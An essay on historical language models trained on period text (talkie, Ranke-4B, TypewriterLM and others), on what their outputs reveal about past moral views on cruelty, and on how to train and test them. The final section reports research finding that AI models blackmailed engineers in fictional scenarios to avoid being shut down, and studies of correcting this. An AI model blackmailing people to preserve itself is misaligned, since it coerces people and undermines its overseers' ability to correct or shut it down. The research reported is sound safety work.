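A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. A training program compares each prediction with the token that follows, then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that token more likely next time. If most texts that discuss flogging thieves call it just, the model will tend to complete "Flogging a thief is" with "just" or something similar. It will also tend to supply the reasons and exceptions those texts give, so developers do not have to write down the era's moral rules.

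At this stage the model only continues text. Developers usually then train it further on questions and answers so that it can hold a conversation.

It would be cheaper to ask a modern model to write like someone from the past, or to fine-tune it (train it a little more) on old books. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested both methods with 250 passages from books of 1905 to 1914, chosen because people now understand their subjects differently. Some passages contained racial generalisations about non-European places, so a convincing imitation had to reproduce attitudes as well as facts. According to *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off, the study argued that neither method removes anachronism.

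### What researchers have built

In an early project, *ProgressGym* (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues used nine centuries of text to produce 18 historical models. They worried that AI systems would spread the moral blind spots of the present, and wanted to develop training methods that learn from how morality has changed. The project's three tasks were following values as they change, predicting the next change, and managing the influence that people and AI systems have on each other's values. Its models were adapted from ones already trained on modern text.

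Newer projects train models from scratch. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe Ranke-4B, a family of models built at the University of Zurich, in *History LLMs*. They report that models trained this way reproduce an era's beliefs and moral judgements more reliably than modern models told to play a part. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest historical model in the table below, released in April 2026. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) extends the approach to Polish.

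| Model | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 80 billion tokens | Separate models for 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens of English, nearly all from books | 1913 |
| talkie | 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases | End of 1930 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 3.1 billion words of Polish | Before 1918 |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | 1840 |

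The English models in the table are poorly suited to studying the defenders of slavery. Their cut-offs fall decades after abolition in the United States, so their training text can include Calhoun's speeches but also two generations of writers who condemned slavery. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, is closer in date but much less capable. When Luo and colleagues asked it about 394 events from before its cut-off, it gave no fully correct answers. Far too little writing survives from ancient Rome to train a capable model from scratch.

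### What a model of 1930 approves of

The most useful published answers about punishment come from Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*. They turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences and had talkie complete each with a one-word judgement followed by a short reason. They drew 25 completions for each sentence and chose one to represent the model, usually one that gave the more common judgement.

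The chosen completion for the death penalty for murderers was "justifiable", on the grounds that no punishment could be too severe for such a dreadful crime. Hitting a child who misbehaves was also "justifiable", on the grounds that it prevents him from doing worse. Marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

The first two reasons appeal to desert and prevention, as Muyart de Vouglans and other defenders of harsh punishment did. Foot would have recognised both as moral reasons. The third is a prediction about how such marriages turn out. A writer who relied on it could have changed his mind after meeting couples who were happy in such marriages, without learning a new concept of wrongness.

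On hitting children and on euthanasia, talkie's 25 completions split between approval and disapproval, which the single completions don't show. The split could reflect a real dispute among writers of the time, or it could just mean that the model had no stable pattern to follow.

Yakura and colleagues also gave the 12 sentences to GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, and the two models took opposite sides on ten. This result exaggerates how much morality has changed, because the researchers chose contested topics and required GPT-5.5 to take a side, which it had often declined to do in earlier trials.

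People who chatted freely with talkie often pointed out that it produced statements endorsing equality in the abstract, but also judgements about particular groups that were hard to reconcile with them. A past endorser of cruelty who talked like this might have been applying a moral concept to only some people. However, a model can also produce this mixture by combining egalitarian sentences from some writers with prejudiced sentences from others, even if no single writer was inconsistent.

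### From a model's output to an era's morality

A model's output is evidence about its training texts, and only indirectly about people. If a model trained on southern writing from before 1830 readily produced condemnation when completing sentences about cruelty to slaves, its texts would probably contain that judgement, as South Carolina's slave code did. Historians can find such passages by reading, but a model could help them compare thousands of variations of a sentence, for example to see whether the condemnation weakens when the victim is a runaway. The results could help them decide where to look in the archive.

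They would then have to check the archive, because a model can produce opinions that nobody held. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions to test how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Most of the correct answers come from texts of the period. Many questions specify a point of view, because people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do now. One asks how the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have described, in 1922, Thomas Babington Macaulay's role in the rise of Western education in India. Basu credited Indians themselves, while a British colonial commission had credited Macaulay.

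Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answer. They did worse than commercial models at writing their own answers, and no model was fully persuasive. A model asked what "the Victorians" thought about flogging may therefore give a caricature or the view of one faction.

Yakura and colleagues compared talkie with the oldest available polls on eight of their topics and found the majority view matched on five. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so a mismatch may mean opinion had changed since 1930. The topics are too few and the polls too late to show that talkie represents public opinion, and the researchers do not claim it does.

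Their main experiment shows how easily people draw that conclusion anyway. Before and after a session with one of the two models, 240 people in Britain and the United States used a seven-point scale to rate how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used the modern model. The participants may have formed a more accurate view of the past, but talkie's opinions on race and punishment are weak evidence about how much ordinary people valued kindness.

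### Who wrote the texts

The training data contains almost nothing in the words of people who could not write or whose writing nobody kept. About 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library collections. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which preserve some of the speech of servants, labourers and thieves, make up 0.07%. The text is therefore much more likely to include an educated writer's description of the crowd at a hanging than a spectator's own opinion of it.

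*On what data is it trained?* quotes the Ranke-4B project page, which compares using the model to interviewing thousands of "educated individuals from 1913". The comparison fairly describes the aim, but it also shows that people without an education are missing. Underwood and colleagues deliberately added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in Bombay, Peking and elsewhere to the 187 texts behind their test. This widens the range of views but does not show how common each view was.

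Educated writers are the past endorsers of cruelty most likely to show signs of competence with moral concepts. Someone who published a defence of torture had practice in giving reasons and answering critics. A model trained on such writers will also produce reasons and replies, which makes it look as if all past endorsers held false moral beliefs rather than lacked moral concepts. Other endorsers may have reasoned as well as the writers did, but the model provides almost no evidence that they did.

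A model's output also cannot settle whether the model grasps the concept of wrongness, because a model might learn which acts people call wrong, and the reasons they give, by tracking patterns of words. Burge's cases suggest that a person can have a concept and misunderstand it, and Fodor required very little for having one. Philosophers who disagree about those cases will probably disagree about models too. The historical question does not depend on the answer, because a model could help historians without grasping the concept, just as an index can help a reader find Seneca's remarks on cruelty.

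A model's mistakes are equally hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software, which garbles many words, achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Contradictions in talkie's answers about justice may therefore come from scanning errors rather than from confusion among past writers.

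The wording of a test also affects a model's score. Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of everyday reasoning questions in the English of around 1800, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%. A moral test in modern English could make a historical model look less competent than it is, a problem like the one villagers faced in Kohlberg's interviews.

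### Later knowledge and later values

A model can also learn things that nobody knew before its cut-off. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The library catalogue listed the year each journal started, so later volumes got into the training data. Talkie likewise has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

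Developers have found ways to reduce such leaks. The Ranke-4B team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible, according to one of its developers in an online discussion (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). Measurable leaks are now small. In Luo and colleagues' strictest test, at most 0.1% of any model's answers showed correct knowledge of later events.

When later text leaks into a historical model's training data, later values are much harder to detect than later facts. A mention of the Civil Rights Act obviously comes from modern text, but a condemnation of whipping prisoners may come from either a modern editor's introduction or a reformer of 1840. Leaked values are especially misleading for judging past endorsers of cruelty, because they would make the writers of an era look more ready to condemn it than they were.

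Training a model to converse can add modern values even if the original texts contained none. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on period material such as etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern Anthropic model, rate its answers, and used the ratings to train it further. They acknowledge that this affects talkie's behaviour. After this process, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on the modern web, and its moral tone may also have shifted.

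Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM. Every answer in its training examples could use only words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". However, modern AI systems wrote some of the questions and helped select the examples.

### Tracing changes in moral language

Other researchers use language models to measure how writing has changed. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) fine-tuned modern models on books from each decade between the 1950s and the 2010s. In one set of prompts about women and the word "fiancé", versions of Google's Gemini gave "heterosexual" in 76% to 80% of answers for every decade up to the 2000s, but in 56% for the 2010s. The matching prompts about men showed almost no change. Such results track what authors took for granted rather than what they thought was right.

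Göttlich and colleagues describe several studies that cover longer periods. Chen, Duffy and Weigand traced the meanings of "race" in British scientific writing over the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and distinguished biological, analytical and social senses. Cummins and Noble studied British wills from 1300 to 1850 and tried to separate sincere religious language from convention. A historian of cruelty would face the same problem, since a lawmaker who calls cruelty "odious" may be repeating a stock phrase.

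The method that Chen and colleagues applied to "race" could also help with "cruel". If writers began to call the treatment of slaves and convicts cruel but still explained cruelty as causing needless suffering, that would suggest that people extended an old concept to new victims. If their explanations changed too, the case for a change of concept would be stronger. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because people can change how they explain a concept they already have.

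### What each diagnosis implies for training

Ordinary chatbots, as well as specialised models, learn from old texts. The historian Benjamin Breen points out in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that their training data includes Victorian advertisements, medieval Persian poetry and Sanskrit commentaries. Developers of ordinary chatbots therefore have to decide too, at least implicitly, what to do with old defences of cruelty.

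If past endorsers of cruelty were incompetent with moral concepts, a model would learn those concepts poorly from their moral claims. A child who learned the word "prime" from someone who thought it meant "large" would have to unlearn much of what she had heard. A developer who accepted this view would have reason to remove those claims from the training data, or to label them as misuses of moral words. The endorsers' writings could still teach a model about grammar, law and trade.

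If the endorsers held false beliefs, their texts also contain sound concepts and many of the reasons needed to correct those beliefs. Thornwell wrote that slaves were his brothers and that Christ had died for them. Training a model on his sermons would expose it to his conclusion that slavery is permissible, but also to premises that count strongly against it. Removing the sermons from the training data would remove both, and would make abolitionist writings harder to follow, since many of them were written in reply to people like him.

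However, a language model learns what writers often said, and nothing in its training makes it favour the better argument. Critics of the arena are rare in the surviving Roman texts, so a model trained on them might often reproduce Cicero's defence of the games but rarely Seneca's complaint, even though both men understood cruelty. Developers who think past endorsers of cruelty held false beliefs therefore still have to help correct those beliefs in the model, for example by including more dissenting texts or by pairing defences of cruelty with replies to them.

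Many endorsers fit neither diagnosis neatly, and for them a mixed approach makes more sense. A Roman text may teach a model well about promises but badly about what anyone owes a captive. Old texts also cannot teach a concept that nobody had yet formed, such as sexual harassment, so a model needs later writing to learn it, however competent the earlier authors were.

Which diagnosis is correct also affects how well ProgressGym's second task, predicting moral change, could work. A method trained on earlier texts has some chance of predicting reforms if reformers mostly drew out the consequences of principles that endorsers already accepted, but less chance if the reforms depended on new concepts. Predicting what people will come to believe also doesn't establish what is right, since later generations can be wrong too.

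### An experiment that could separate the two

Researchers could use a model trained on an era's texts to test whether those texts contain a sound concept of cruelty, along with a false premise that keeps it from being applied to outsiders. The experiment would begin with pairs of short passages in the language of the time. In one passage, an apprentice breaks a jug and his master beats him until he cannot stand. The other passage is the same except that the boy is a slave. Researchers would measure how likely the model is to continue each passage with condemnation.

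Researchers would then add a sentence that contradicts a common excuse, such as "The slave feels the blows as keenly as the master's own son would." As a control, they would add an irrelevant fact of similar length, such as where the boy was born. They would also repeat the test with convicts, adding that the condemned man is innocent.

| Result | Most natural reading of the texts |
|---|---|
| The model condemns the beating of the apprentice, and of the slave once the passage says how much he suffers. | The writers had the concept but held a false factual belief about slaves. |
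| It condemns the beating of the slave only after the passage also says that his pain matters as much as anyone's. | The writers had the concept but held a false moral belief about whose pain counts. |
| It condemns only the beating of the apprentice, whatever the passage adds. | The writers used a narrower concept, or held a false belief that these premises do not touch. |
| Its verdicts on both boys are erratic. | The writers had a poor grasp of the concept, or the model is too weak to test. |

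The second result would be less impressive than the first, because a sentence saying that the slave's pain matters comes close to stating the conclusion. To interpret the last result, researchers would need a comparison model, such as the "modern twin" of talkie that Levine and colleagues trained with the same design and amount of computation but on text from the modern web. If a twin gave steady verdicts on the same passages and the historical model did not, model size could not explain the difference, but errors in the scanned training text still could.

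A more serious difficulty is that the added sentence may indicate who is probably writing. Most authors who stressed how much slaves suffered opposed slavery, so a model might produce condemnation simply because the passage now resembles an abolitionist pamphlet. Researchers could attribute the same words to a slave trader, or train a second model without any antislavery writing. The second approach would be laborious. Yakura and colleagues, who consider removing the Second World War from a training set, note that simple filtering would not work because nearly all the text of the period refers to the war. The same is probably true of slavery in the American South.

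The experiment should also use models without conversational training, to keep out the influence of modern AI judges. Even a clear result would apply only to the writers of the texts, not to everyone who shared their opinions.

Yakura and colleagues suggest training a model on one person's writings up to a certain date and comparing its output with what that person wrote later, which would allow a more direct check. William Henry Brisbane, who defended slavery in 1835 and later turned against it, would be a good subject if enough of his writing survives. If a model trained on his early writings moved towards his later views when given Wayland's arguments, this would support the view that those writings already contained the basis for his change of mind.

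### How far later training changes moral judgement

The choice of texts would matter less if developers could easily correct what a model absorbs from old ones. The best recent evidence on this concerns modern models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *How Anthropic aligns its models* attributes the behaviour to initial training on text and reports that later training in ordinary conversation had not covered such situations.

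*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced this to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to the same examples reduced it to 3%. The researchers also trained a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. Training on those examples improved the model's results on the test but not in separate audits.

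These results suggest that moral training can carry over to quite different situations, and does so better when it includes reasons. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to keep old texts and correct their errors. But Kutasov and colleagues measured how Claude models acted in invented dilemmas, not how they judged cruelty. Those models had also learned from modern writing that condemns blackmail, so the extra training may have strengthened a pattern that was already common. A model trained only on texts from before 1830 would have far fewer condemnations of slavery to build on.

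Researchers could try the same method on a period-trained model. They could give it a few thousand arguments against torturing convicts, all in the language of the time, and then test whether it also condemns torturing slaves and prisoners of war. If it does, the period texts already contained much of what was needed to correct it, as the diagnosis of false belief predicts. If researchers had to teach it about each group separately, that would count in favour of the diagnosis of missing concepts, unless a matching model trained on modern texts had the same trouble.
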